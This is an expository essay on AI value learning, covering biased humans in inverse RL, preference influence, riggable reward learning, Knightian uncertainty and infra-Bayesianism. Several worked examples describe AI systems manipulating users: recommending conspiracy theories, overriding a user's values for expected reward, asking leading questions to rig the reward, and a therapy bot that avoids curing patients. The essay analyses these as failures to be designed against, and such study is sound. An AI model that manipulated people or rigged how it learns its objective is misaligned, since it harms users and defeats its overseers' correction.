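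In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose a doughnut gives her 12 at once and −8 one step later, while the café gives her 2 at once and 6 one step later. The café's total is 8 and the doughnut's is 4. With *k* = 1, when the doughnut shop is four steps away and the café five, the café is worth 1.19 to her and the doughnut 1.07, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 8 and the café, now one step away, is worth 3, so she goes in. A sophisticated person with similar tastes would take a longer route that avoids the shop.

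Evans and colleagues' program infers a person's tastes, beliefs, discounting and randomness together from the path they take. In one test, a person went to a doughnut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. Standard IRL would infer a preference for doughnuts and treat the café visit as a random slip. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, because the detour looked like an attempt to avoid temptation.

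They compared the program with human judges. When 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and usually preferred the café, they gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In a second experiment, 71 people without this information wrote their own explanations, and the program agreed with them on the three most plausible kinds. Explanations based on false beliefs or ordinary preferences now rated higher than those based on temptation. When the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, 54% of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café.

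That is close to the program's 59%, but with a margin of error of 7 points, people could also have been evenly divided. The experiments also test only whether the program's inferences match those of onlookers, who may share a mistaken idea of what somebody wants. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

### What remains hidden when the bias is known

An AI may be unable to infer what is best for a person from their behaviour, even if it knows exactly how they discount future rewards. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved this for every form of discounting other than exponential (γᵗ).

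Skalse and Abate's example is a person who can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits. The person can go home instead of buying or exercising, and going home is worth 0. In the table below, the first person has Skalse and Abate's numbers, and the second would behave the same way.

| | Buying | Exercising | Afterwards | Undiscounted total for all three | Best plan without discounting |
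| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person | −1 | −16 | 30 | 13 | Buy and exercise |
| Second person | 1 | 2 | −6 | −3 | Buy and go home |

Suppose both are naive and discount by 1/(1 + *t*). At the start, the first person values buying a membership at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, because they expect to exercise. The second person values it at 1, because they like having a membership and expect to go home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 to the first person and 2 − 6/2 = −1 to the second. So both buy a membership and then go home. If they sometimes choose at random, they also make the same random errors equally often.

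An AI that is meant to correct for people's impatience should encourage the first person to exercise and leave the second alone. But it can't tell them apart, no matter how long it watches, because both buy gym memberships and then go home instead of exercising.

Skalse and Abate describe this ambiguity exactly for naive and for sophisticated people who make random slips. These people's behaviour determines the reward function only up to changes that raise or lower the value of every action in a state by the same amount. In the gym, there is only one thing to do after exercising, so its reward can be anything if the earlier rewards make up for the difference. Skalse and Abate also prove that, in nearly every environment in which the task must end, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. The only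 exception is when the exponential discounting gives the next step the same weight, relative to the present, as the person does.

These theorems are about behaviour in a single environment. A new choice could help the AI tell the two people apart. For example, only the second person would accept an offer to skip the after-effects of exercise for a small fee. The AI could also ask them.

People also make mistakes because they are inexperienced. A user who tries blue feed for a week may only be finding out what it does, rather than showing a preference for it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an AI that watches someone who is still learning to act well. They assume either that the person's regret vanishes over time or that the person's behaviour approaches the best possible, apart from random slips. They prove guarantees for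 some learning algorithms and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

### Means, ends and false beliefs

An AI that learns from comparisons can also mistake a means for an end, like the agent of Marklund and colleagues that stays for ever in a state worth −1 on the way to its goal. They measure this error by mixing the true reward *r* with V, the value of being in a state if one acts well afterwards:

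learned reward = (1 − β)*r* + βV.

In that example, a β of only 0.03 is enough to make the agent stay, because staying then appears to earn 1.94 per step, while heading for the goal appears to earn 1.00. If people compare single steps and judge them entirely by V, the standard method of learning from comparisons produces β = 1.

The error is this harmful only if good states are hard to revisit and the steps towards them are easy to repeat. Marklund and colleagues describe a real case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top of a ladder and stayed there instead of fetching a key. They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist might keep asking them to resist their compulsions for a minute at a time and never build up to a cure, because a cured patient would give it no further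 reward.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a correction that assumes a person scores a short clip of an agent's behaviour by adding the rewards *r* in it to V(*s*), the person's estimate of the total reward that will follow the clip's last state *s*. The AI then infers *r* and V separately.

In Marklund and Van Roy's example, a robot has to reach some treasure on a grid quickly. One clip shows it taking a single step to the left edge, and the other shows it taking two steps. Someone who thinks the robot will come out on the right-hand side prefers the first clip. If the AI assumes that the person understands the grid, it may conclude that they value the left edge. Under Marklund and Van Roy's model, the AI instead attributes the choice to V, which can be wrong without affecting *r*. They prove that if *r* and V fit all the person's preferences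 between clips, *r* ranks complete futures correctly. The proof assumes that a reward function can express the person's preferences about complete futures, and that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue. The model corrects for false beliefs, but not for a reward function that changes between comparisons.

Experimental evidence now shows that false beliefs affect feedback. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang asked 211 people, mostly undergraduates at Arizona State University, to help an elf plan a route past cliffs to a cookie. They told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery, but everyone had the same goal. The instructions changed people's beliefs about the danger, and those beliefs affected their feedback, whether they compared routes, corrected them or placed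 obstacles to make the elf replan. An AI that ignored these beliefs could wrongly conclude that one group preferred longer routes for their own sake.

### When the AI changes the person

In the models so far, the AI only observes people, but an AI that advises or entertains them also influences what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this influence with a **dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP)**, which adds the person's "cognitive state" θ to an ordinary MDP. This state includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

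In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. If it stops, he returns to normal. Normal Bob never wants to see this material, even at times when he would believe it, while conspiracy-theorist Bob always wants to see it. Carroll and colleagues call such a problem **normatively ambiguous**, because no policy is best according to both Bobs' reward functions. A designer has to choose an objective that determines whose judgement counts at each step.

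| Objective | If Bob starts out normal | If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward: judge each step by Bob's reward function at that step | Always show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
| Initial reward: judge every step by the reward function Bob started with | Never show them | Always show them |

Under the real-time objective, the first showing gives a reward of −100, because the normal Bob hates it, and each later one gives 100. The total over ten steps is 800. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective. They show that although an AI that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, a short horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

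A user could try to steer a system that learns from clicks by clicking only on things they would later approve of, though a user with a strong present bias might not manage it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) addresses alignment through interaction with people whose preferences are inconsistent.

The initial-reward objective protects the normal Bob but can also lock in bad initial values. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the values of a patient, Charlie, while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging that thinking, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question it.

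They compare eight objectives and find that each either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. One of their own proposals rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. This seems right for Bob. But suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for fast food, and later asks it for a burger. Whatever the assistant does, one of her selves objects. If an AI may influence a person only when all of that person's possible selves agree, it will often have to do nothing.

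The mathematics may not contain the information needed to choose between the objectives. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story in Bob's example can make the influence seem good, even if every number stays the same. For example, "conspiracy theories" could become "piano lessons" for a child who hates practising but would come to love it. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which self has authority.

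Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using the planner to detect manipulation. If an AI shows the user a manipulative advert and the user buys a heater, the AI can attribute the purchase to a failure of the user's planner and leave R unchanged. It has then **overridden** the user's values, meaning it has put the user in a situation where they act badly by the standards of R.

This definition is too broad, because it also counts an AI as overriding people's values when it fails to make them perfectly rational. An AI that maximises expected reward may choose to override people's values. Suppose it is 99% sure of the user's true reward function, under which the best ordinary life is worth 50. It could instead make the user want something very easy to provide, giving them a life worth 49.8 by their true values and 100 by the new ones. If the AI assigns a 1% probability to the new values having been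 right all along, this life has an expected value of 0.99 × 49.8 + 0.01 × 100 = 50.3. The AI would therefore manipulate the user, despite being almost certain that this makes their life worse.

### Learning that the AI can't rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied AIs that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. Such an AI may manipulate the learning process, refuse to learn, or "learn" things it already knows. It may even choose an action that is worse than another under every reward function it is considering.

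Suppose the user is equally likely to want tomatoes or cucumbers. Tomatoes are worth 10 to a user who wants tomatoes, cucumbers are worth 4 to one who wants cucumbers, and the wrong crop is worth nothing. If the AI asks a neutral question and grows what the user names, it expects a value of 7. If it asks a leading question, the user always says "tomatoes" but is annoyed, which reduces the value by 1. An AI that takes the answer at face value expects 9, so it asks the leading question.

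Growing tomatoes without asking would be better by 1 whichever crop the user wants, since it produces the same tomatoes without the annoyance. The AI asks anyway, because without an answer it still has even odds on the two reward functions and values tomatoes at only 5. Asking annoys the user but lets the AI evaluate itself by the reward function that is easier to satisfy.

A learning process is **unriggable** if the AI's actions can't change, on average, which reward function it ends up with. This prevents the AI from steering the process towards a reward function that is easier to maximise. The process in the example is riggable because the leading question raises the chance of ending up with the tomato reward function from 50% to 100%.

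A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if it works by learning facts about the environment. The AI could treat the user's taste as a fact that exists before it asks, as in one of Everitt and colleagues' fixes for reward tampering. The answer to a leading question is then no evidence, because the user would have said "tomatoes" whatever their taste. The AI's odds stay even, and it has no reason to annoy the user.

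Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough. To see why the size of the set matters, suppose a coin under a cup decides whether the AI is rewarded for tomatoes (heads) or cucumbers (tails), and the AI may turn the coin over before anyone looks. If the coin is fair in every possible environment, turning it over doesn't change the odds, so the process is unriggable even though the AI influences the result. If the set also includes environments where the coin is biased, turning it over can change the odds, so the process is riggable.

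Uninfluenceable learning requires a fact for the AI to learn. If the user's taste changes during a conversation, it isn't clear whether that fact is what they wanted before the conversation or what they want after it.

### One player for each history

Kosoy proposes letting the user's beliefs change as well as their rewards. Her scheme for learning values through questions would normally judge the AI by subjective regret, which compares it with an agent that knows what the user knows. This requires the user to have a prior and update it consistently. But real users are fickle, and one may put the chance that red feed is harmful at 30% on Monday and 70% on Tuesday without any new evidence.

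She therefore extends her game between the selves to have one player for each history instead of one for each state. Each player has its own reward function and its own beliefs about the world, including what the user will believe later. A player's payoff is its expected utility under that reward function and those beliefs. A player may be unsure what its own reward function is.

The **Bellman error** of an action is how much worse it is for the current player than the best available action, given what later players will do. Kosoy defines the AI's regret as the sum of these errors over the players that actually move. This regret is zero in equilibrium. It equals ordinary subjective regret if the user has a single reward function and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

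Suppose today's user wants either a wild meadow or a vegetable plot and thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. The right one is worth 10 and the other 0. The user thinks that spending a day in each kind of garden would let them choose correctly 90% of the time but would subtract 1 from the total value. A salesman could instead persuade them to want plastic plants, which are worth 0 to today's user whichever garden is right.

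| What the AI does today | What happens next | Value to today's user | Bellman error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plants a garden | It is the right one half the time | 5 | 3 |
| Arranges the visits | The user chooses correctly 90% of the time | 8 | 0 |
| Invites the salesman | The user wants plastic plants and gets them | 0 | 8 |

Both the visits and the salesman would change what the user asks for. Kosoy calls the change from the visits "legitimate", because the user forms more accurate beliefs about a reward function they already have. The change from the salesman is "illegitimate", because the reward function itself changes. The AI has a reason to encourage legitimate changes and avoid illegitimate ones. It will also leave decisions to the user's later selves to the extent that the present self expects them to know better. This improves on the initial-reward objective, which would never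 let Charlie find out that he had been wrong about himself.

The distinction depends on what the user believes today about the sources of change. If they think the salesman is a good judge of what they really want, the AI will count a visit from him as learning and arrange one.

Another weakness, according to Kosoy, is that the regret bound assumes the AI can model the user's beliefs accurately. If those beliefs are too complex for any model the AI considers, the bound guarantees nothing. The AI might still capture some features of the beliefs and act on those, but this may not be enough. Kosoy worries about an AI of intermediate ability that is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but can't model the user well enough to know that it shouldn't. An AI either more or less capable than this might be safer. She therefore wants a separate limit on harm that doesn't depend on an accurate model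 of the user.

### Where moral growth fits

Suppose a user keeps hens in cramped cages and, after a year of looking after them, decides that this is wrong. If they always cared about suffering and have now learnt that hens suffer, the change is legitimate, and the AI should have encouraged them to spend time with the hens. If they did not care about hens before and now do, their reward function has changed, and the AI should have kept them away from the cages.

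The user could behave identically in both cases, so the AI faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. The user's own account is only weak evidence, because they may say they finally saw the truth, and Bob would say the same about his conspiracy theories.

There may also be no fact about which description is correct. If people build their preferences from reasons as they go, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think, the user may have had no settled view about hens until they had to form one. New parents, for example, usually come to care about their child more than almost anything else. It would be odd to say either that they discovered a preference they had always had or that the child corrupted them.

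Kosoy's model can partly accommodate such cases. As with a frozen reward function, today's user can want their later selves to be free to change their minds, perhaps only through reflection or friendship. The AI would then have a reason to allow these changes even though they don't count as learning. But this helps only if today's user approves of how the change happens. Moral growth often begins with an experience the person would have preferred to avoid. A user who found the hens upsetting, for example, might have asked the AI to look after them instead.

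## Rewards under Knightian uncertainty

A user who has not decided whether hens or insects matter morally may have no idea which view they would reach. A Knightian model represents this user's values as a set of reward functions, without assigning probabilities to them.

Suppose aphids are eating the tomatoes in the greenhouse. The AI can spray them, cover the plants with nets, or leave the aphids alone. The user's set contains two reward functions. The crop reward counts only the harvest, and the insect reward also counts what happens to the aphids.

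| Action | Crop reward | Insect reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spray | 10 | 1 |
| Nets | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Leave the aphids alone | 0 | 6 |

### Unknown facts, unknown values and unsettled values

The AI may be unsure what to do because it doesn't know the environment. For example, it may not know whether an aphid spray also kills bees, which it could learn by testing the spray on one plant. It may also not know which reward function the user has, in which case it can ask. But the user may have thought about aphids for years without deciding whether they matter. The user's honest answer is then "I don't know", and asking again won't improve it.

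A set of reward functions can represent values that the user knows but the AI doesn't, or values that the user hasn't settled. In the first case, one function in the set is correct and the AI can look for it, but in the second there may be no correct function. Unsettled values also differ from a conflict between selves, in which each self has a definite ranking.

Insect pain is harder to classify. A user who cares about all pain may have no idea whether aphids feel any, in which case only their beliefs are unsettled. But if they knew everything about aphids and still couldn't decide whether aphids count, their values would be unsettled. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls the first case "indecisiveness in beliefs" and models it with one utility function and many probability distributions. It calls the second "indecisiveness in tastes" and models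 it with one distribution and many utility functions. Economists usually use "Knightian uncertainty" to mean the first, whereas Kosoy's fifth model is about uncertainty over rewards.

### Preferences with gaps

Spraying is better than nets under the crop reward and worse under the insect reward, so the user doesn't rank either above the other. They aren't equally good either. If they were, a small improvement to the nets would make nets the better choice. But improved nets worth 4.6 under both reward functions would still be worse than spraying under the crop reward. The user's preferences are therefore **incomplete**, which violates the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

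Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of their theory without that axiom. (One of his theorems was false as stated, and Aumann (1964) corrected it by adding conditions.) He looked for a single utility function that agrees with every preference the person has. One such function is the sum of the two rewards, which gives spraying 11, nets 9 and leaving the aphids alone 6. Another is the crop reward plus twice the insect reward, which gives them 12, 13.5 and 12. The first function recommends spraying and the second recommends nets. An AI that has only one of these functions can't tell which of the function's rankings came from the user and which were added where the user had none.

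Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, keep the gaps by using a set of utility functions U. A lottery *p* is at least as good as a lottery *q* if and only if

E*ₚ*[*u*] ≥ E*_q*[*u*] for every *u* in U.

They prove that such a set exists if the space of prizes is compact (as any finite list of prizes is) and the preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom. So a person who gives up completeness but keeps the other axioms behaves like our user, who has a set of reward functions and requires all of them to agree.

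Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, applies the same idea to beliefs and adds an assumption of **inertia**: a person leaves the status quo only for something they prefer to it. Without inertia, gaps in the user's ranking can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose the AI accepts any change that the user doesn't rank as worse. It could switch from spraying to nets, and then from nets to a stale spray worth 9 under the crop reward and 0.5 under the insect reward. The user ranks neither change as worse, but the stale spray is worse than the original one under both reward functions. With inertia, the AI would have kept the original spray. It would also have kept nets if the greenhouse had started with them, so whether the AI sprays the aphids depends on what the user was already doing.

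Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* reports some evidence that people have such gaps in their preferences. They designed choices in which some patterns of response fit Bewley's theory but not theories that assume completeness.

### Four rules and their scales

Unanimity does not rank any of the three actions above another, so an AI that has to act needs another rule. **Maximin** picks the action with the best worst case. The worst cases are 1 for spraying, 4.5 for nets and 0 for leaving the aphids alone, so maximin picks nets.

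**Minimax regret** picks the action with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the loss relative to the best action for the same reward function. Spraying has no regret under the crop reward and a regret of 6 − 1 = 5 under the insect reward. Nets have regrets of 5.5 and 1.5, and leaving the aphids alone has regrets of 10 and 0. The largest regrets are 5 for spraying, 5.5 for nets and 10 for leaving the aphids alone, so minimax regret picks spraying.

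Adding 10 to every value in the insect column changes no preference, because all three actions improve by the same amount. Multiplying the column's original values by three also changes no preference.

| Rule | Original numbers | Insect reward plus 10 | Insect reward times 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |
| Maximin | Nets | Spray | Nets |
| Minimax regret | Spray | Spray | Nets |
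| Average at even odds | Spray | Spray | Tie between nets and leaving the aphids alone |

Adding 10 raises the worst case of spraying from 1 to 10, while the worst case of nets stays at 4.5. Tripling the insect reward raises the largest regret of spraying from 5 to 15, while the largest regret of nets stays at 5.5. In both cases, the AI changes its action even though what the user wants has not changed.

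Dubra and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem that explains why. The set U still represents the same preferences if we multiply any of its functions by a positive number, add a constant to one, or include mixtures of them. The preferences therefore don't determine how much a point of crop reward is worth in points of insect reward. Minimax regret needs that exchange rate because it compares differences in one column with differences in the other. Maximin compares the values themselves, so it also needs a common zero. Averaging needs the exchange rate too, because tripling the insect reward has the same effect as changing the odds from even to three to one in its favor.

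A designer could rescale both columns so that the best action scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Maximin and minimax regret then both pick nets. But suppose the shed also contains a smoke bomb that would ruin the crop and kill every insect in the garden, worth 0 under the crop reward and −94 under the insect reward. Including it stretches the insect scale so far that spraying scores 0.95 on it, and both rules switch to spraying even though nobody would use the smoke bomb.

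The user could supply the missing exchange rate by judging how bad it would be to spray if insects matter, compared with losing the crop if they don't. Some people can make this comparison. If the user can't, the designer must supply the exchange rate for any rule that always picks one action.

### Asking only the questions that matter

The scale is less of a problem when the values are settled but the AI doesn't know them. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, study an AI that knows its MDP but has only an upper and a lower limit for the reward of each action in each state. The AI looks for the policy π that achieves

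min over π of max over R of [V*(R) − V(π, R)],

where R ranges over the reward functions within the limits, V(π, R) is the value of the policy under R, and V*(R) is the value of the best policy under R. If the result is 2, no other policy can beat the AI's by more than 2, whichever reward function is correct.

The policy may choose at random, which often lowers the largest regret. In the aphid example, spraying with probability 4/9 and otherwise using nets has an expected regret of about 3.06 under both reward functions, while always spraying has a largest regret of 5.

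The AI reduces the regret further by asking yes-or-no questions such as "Is this reward at least *b*?", with *b* halfway between the reward's lower and upper limits, so each answer halves the range. A user who doesn't think in numbers can instead choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. These choices put all the rewards on one scale.

Regan and Boutilier choose which reward to ask about based on how wide its range is and how often the AI's current policy, or the rival policy that causes its largest regret, would earn it. This is better than the obvious strategy of asking about the reward with the widest range, because a very uncertain reward isn't worth asking about if neither policy ever earns it.

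They tested this on 20 random problems, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The AI found a policy with zero regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50, but needed the rest to prove it. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. The widest-range strategy cut them to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. A larger problem, in which the AI divided computing resources between two servers, had 900 unknown rewards. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 12% of the rewards. When the AI used maximin instead, it asked about 68% of them and chose worse policies.

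These results are good, but the users were simulated and each had an exact reward function. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as a sign that the reward is close to *b*. That makes sense for someone who finds two options nearly equal, but it would be a mistake for our user, who is unsure about spraying because its value is either 10 or 1.

### The axioms behind maximin

The best-known argument for maximin is about beliefs. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) give conditions under which a person values an action *f* at

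min over P in C of E*_P*[*u*(*f*)],

where *u* is a utility function and C is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. The person's preferences must be complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic (an action that is at least as good whatever happens is at least as good overall). Two further axioms replace the usual independence axiom.

- **Uncertainty aversion:** if two actions are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
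- **Certainty-independence:** mixing two actions with the same *certain* outcome, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

Suppose a packet contains 90 tomato seeds. Thirty will grow red tomatoes, and the other 60 will grow black or yellow ones in an unknown proportion. The AI draws one seed and wins 1 if it names the colour correctly. Naming black is worth 0 in the worst case, because there may be no black seeds, and the same is true of yellow. But if the AI tosses a coin to decide between black and yellow, it wins with probability ⅓ whatever the mix. Under ordinary independence, a coin toss between two equally good bets can't be better than either bet. Uncertainty aversion allows it to be better, because the toss protects the AI against a bad mix.

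Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin model gives up independence to keep completeness, whereas Bewley's model gives up completeness to keep independence. A maximin agent can therefore always rank its options, but its ranking includes an aversion to uncertainty that some people don't share.

The theorem also doesn't justify maximin over a set of reward functions. It has many probability distributions but only one utility function, so all the utilities are on the same scale. Adding 10 to *u* adds 10 under every distribution and doesn't change how the options rank. In the aphid example, each reward function has its own scale, and the axioms don't provide a way to compare them.

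### Updating without breaking a plan

Learning is also harder with a set of probability distributions. An AI that updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule, the obvious method, may abandon its own plans.

Suppose the AI wins 1 if the seed turns out to be yellow. If it isn't yellow, the AI is told so, and it then wins 1 if it correctly names red or black. Before the draw, if the AI plans to name black, its probability of winning is exactly ⅔, because it wins with a black or yellow seed. If it plans to name red, it wins with a red or yellow seed, and the probability of that could be as low as ⅓. So it plans to name black.

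Now the AI learns that the seed isn't yellow. After it updates each distribution, the probability of red is between ⅓ and 1, and the probability of black is between 0 and ⅔. The worst cases are ⅓ and 0, so the AI names red. It has abandoned its plan even though nothing unexpected happened. Kosoy describes this problem in an AXRP podcast interview and says one way to avoid it is to choose a whole policy in advance and stick to it.

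The other way is to change the update rule. In infra-Bayesianism, the theory Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, the AI also keeps track of what it would have won in the cases that didn't happen. Let *k* be the share of black seeds in the packet, so the share of yellow seeds is ⅔ − *k*. After learning that the seed isn't yellow, the AI keeps the original probabilities of ⅓ for red and *k* for black, and adds an offset of ⅔ − *k*, the amount it expected to win from yellow seeds.

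| Choice | Value | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name red | ⅓ + (⅔ − *k*) = 1 − *k* | ⅓ |
| Name black | *k* + (⅔ − *k*) = ⅔ | ⅔ |

The AI now names black, as planned. The offset matters because *k* affects both parts. Naming black is a bad bet if the packet has few black seeds, but such a packet would have had many yellow seeds to make up for that.

The offset depends on the reward, so the AI can't update its beliefs independently of its values. An AI that considers several reward functions would need a separate offset for each. This makes it harder to combine infra-Bayesian beliefs with a Knightian model of the user.

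### Environments too complex to model

Kosoy's main reason for using sets is that an AI can't have an exact model of the real world. Ordinary Bayesian guarantees assume **realizability**, meaning that the true environment is one of the AI's hypotheses. But the world contains the AI itself, as well as people and other AIs that may be just as complex. The AI can only work with hypotheses that are simpler than itself, so none of them can describe such a world completely.

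*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes an AI that assumes a coin has a fixed bias and estimates it from past tosses. In fact the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the AI assigns a probability of about ⅔ to the side that won't come up at all in the next run. Each run is twice as long as the previous one, so the AI is wrong for longer each time, and more data never fixes this.

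An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a credal set, which can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. In a version of Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and the hypothesis is that every even-numbered bit is 0. The credal set contains every distribution for which this is true, including those in which no computer could predict the odd-numbered bits. A Bayesian could average over the set, but the result would be a single distribution that assigns definite probabilities to the odd-numbered bits too.

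The AI has a prior over many such hypotheses. It values a policy by averaging the worst cases from each credal set, weighted by the prior. If the real world belongs to one of the sets, the AI can learn this and exploit the regularity. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes a similar use for MDPs with too many states. The AI groups the states and uses credal sets for the transitions between groups, and it still has performance guarantees for the full MDP. Kosoy has also used infra-Bayesianism to build a physicalist theory in which values are about computations.

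Gelb's main example is a bet against Omega, an agent that is very good at predicting its opponent. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes", and Omega picks which one to ask. The opponent gains 1.1 for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one, and may refuse to bet. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks his answer can't affect the truth and he has an even chance of being right, so he expects to gain 0.05 by betting. But Omega knows how Bob would answer both questions and asks one he will get wrong if there is one. Bob is right about both only a quarter of the time, so he loses 0.475 on average (¼ × 1.1 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475).

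Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, doesn't assign probabilities to how Omega picks the question. However she bets, her credal set contains a distribution under which she loses on average. Refusing to bet is worth 0 under every distribution, so she refuses.

A commenter on Gelb's essay objects that an AI doesn't always need to simulate something to learn about it. Suppose an unknown function gives either the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but the AI can find out which function it is by asking for its value on a single network in which every point is connected to every other. A reply accepts the example but calls such cases contrived. According to the reply, it is extremely implausible that anyone could write down a class of hypotheses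 that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe. The reply is convincing about the universe, but the objection still matters for smaller problems, where an exact model may be unnecessary.

### A working infra-Bayesian agent

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent handles only problems with no states and finitely many outcomes. When given a single distribution instead of a set of them, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

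In one task, the agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 or 0. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change at every step, perhaps because an opponent is choosing them. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compare it with Bayesian agents that are each certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. Some of these agents pull arm 1 and do worse in the worst case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian who considered all the permitted pairs equally likely would also pull arm 2, so the task mainly shows that a Bayesian's choice can depend on an arbitrary prior.

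Another task is a version of **Newcomb's problem**. One box always contains $1. A second box contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the second box yields an average of 10α dollars, and taking both yields 11 − 10α. These are equal at α = 0.55. Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It took only the second box when α was above 0.55 and both boxes when α was below 0.55, which is the best policy.

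The most informative task contains a possible trap. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the world is risky rather than safe, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported figures imply that this chance is 1% per pull and that each run has 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in the table choose the action with the highest expected value.

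| Agent | Share of worlds that are risky | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infra-Bayesian | 99% | 9.60 | 4.0% |
| Bayesian, expects 99% | 99% | 9.60 | 4.0% |
| Bayesian, expects 1% | 99% | 609.60 | 65.0% |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1% | 39.60 | 0% |
| Bayesian, expects 1% | 1% | 0.40 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian, because the infra-Bayesian agent learnt which arm gave more reward and then avoided that arm.

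This caution is worthwhile if the chance of a risky world is above 4%, because avoiding the better arm loses 0.4 per pull in a safe world, while pulling it loses 9.6 per pull on average in a risky one. Designers who are confident that the risk is below 4% should give the AI their estimate. Those who have no idea whether it is 1% or 50% have a good reason to use the set.

### AIXI and the Choquet integral

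AIXI can't drop the hypotheses that stop making predictions, because no algorithm can identify them all. When Wyeth and Hutter treat the probability these hypotheses leave unassigned as ignorance instead of the agent's death, each hypothesis becomes a credal set. The set contains every distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the hypothesis does.

They calculate expected utility over such a set with a **Choquet integral**, which for a utility *u* that is never negative is

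∫ ν(*u* ≥ *x*) d*x*, with *x* running from 0 upwards.

Here ν(*u* ≥ *x*) is the minimum probability, under the hypothesis, of a utility of at least *x*. Suppose a hypothesis gives a probability of 0.5 to a green day worth 10 and 0.3 to a yellow day worth 4, and makes no prediction for the remaining 0.2. If these are the only kinds of day, the AI is certain of at least 4 and has at least a 0.5 chance of getting 6 more, so the integral is 4 + 0.5 × 6 = 7. Maximin gives the same answer, because in the worst case all the missing probability belongs to the yellow day.

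Other ways of treating the missing 0.2 of probability give different values. If it means death, worth 0, the value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2. If the AI scales up the known probabilities to add up to 1, the value is 7.75.

Wyeth and Hutter use this to generalise AIXI from sums of rewards to any continuous utility function on histories, and prove that an optimal policy exists. AIXI's usual value is a special case of the Choquet integral when the minimum reward is 0, because the worst continuation is then an endless run of zeros, which has the same value as death.

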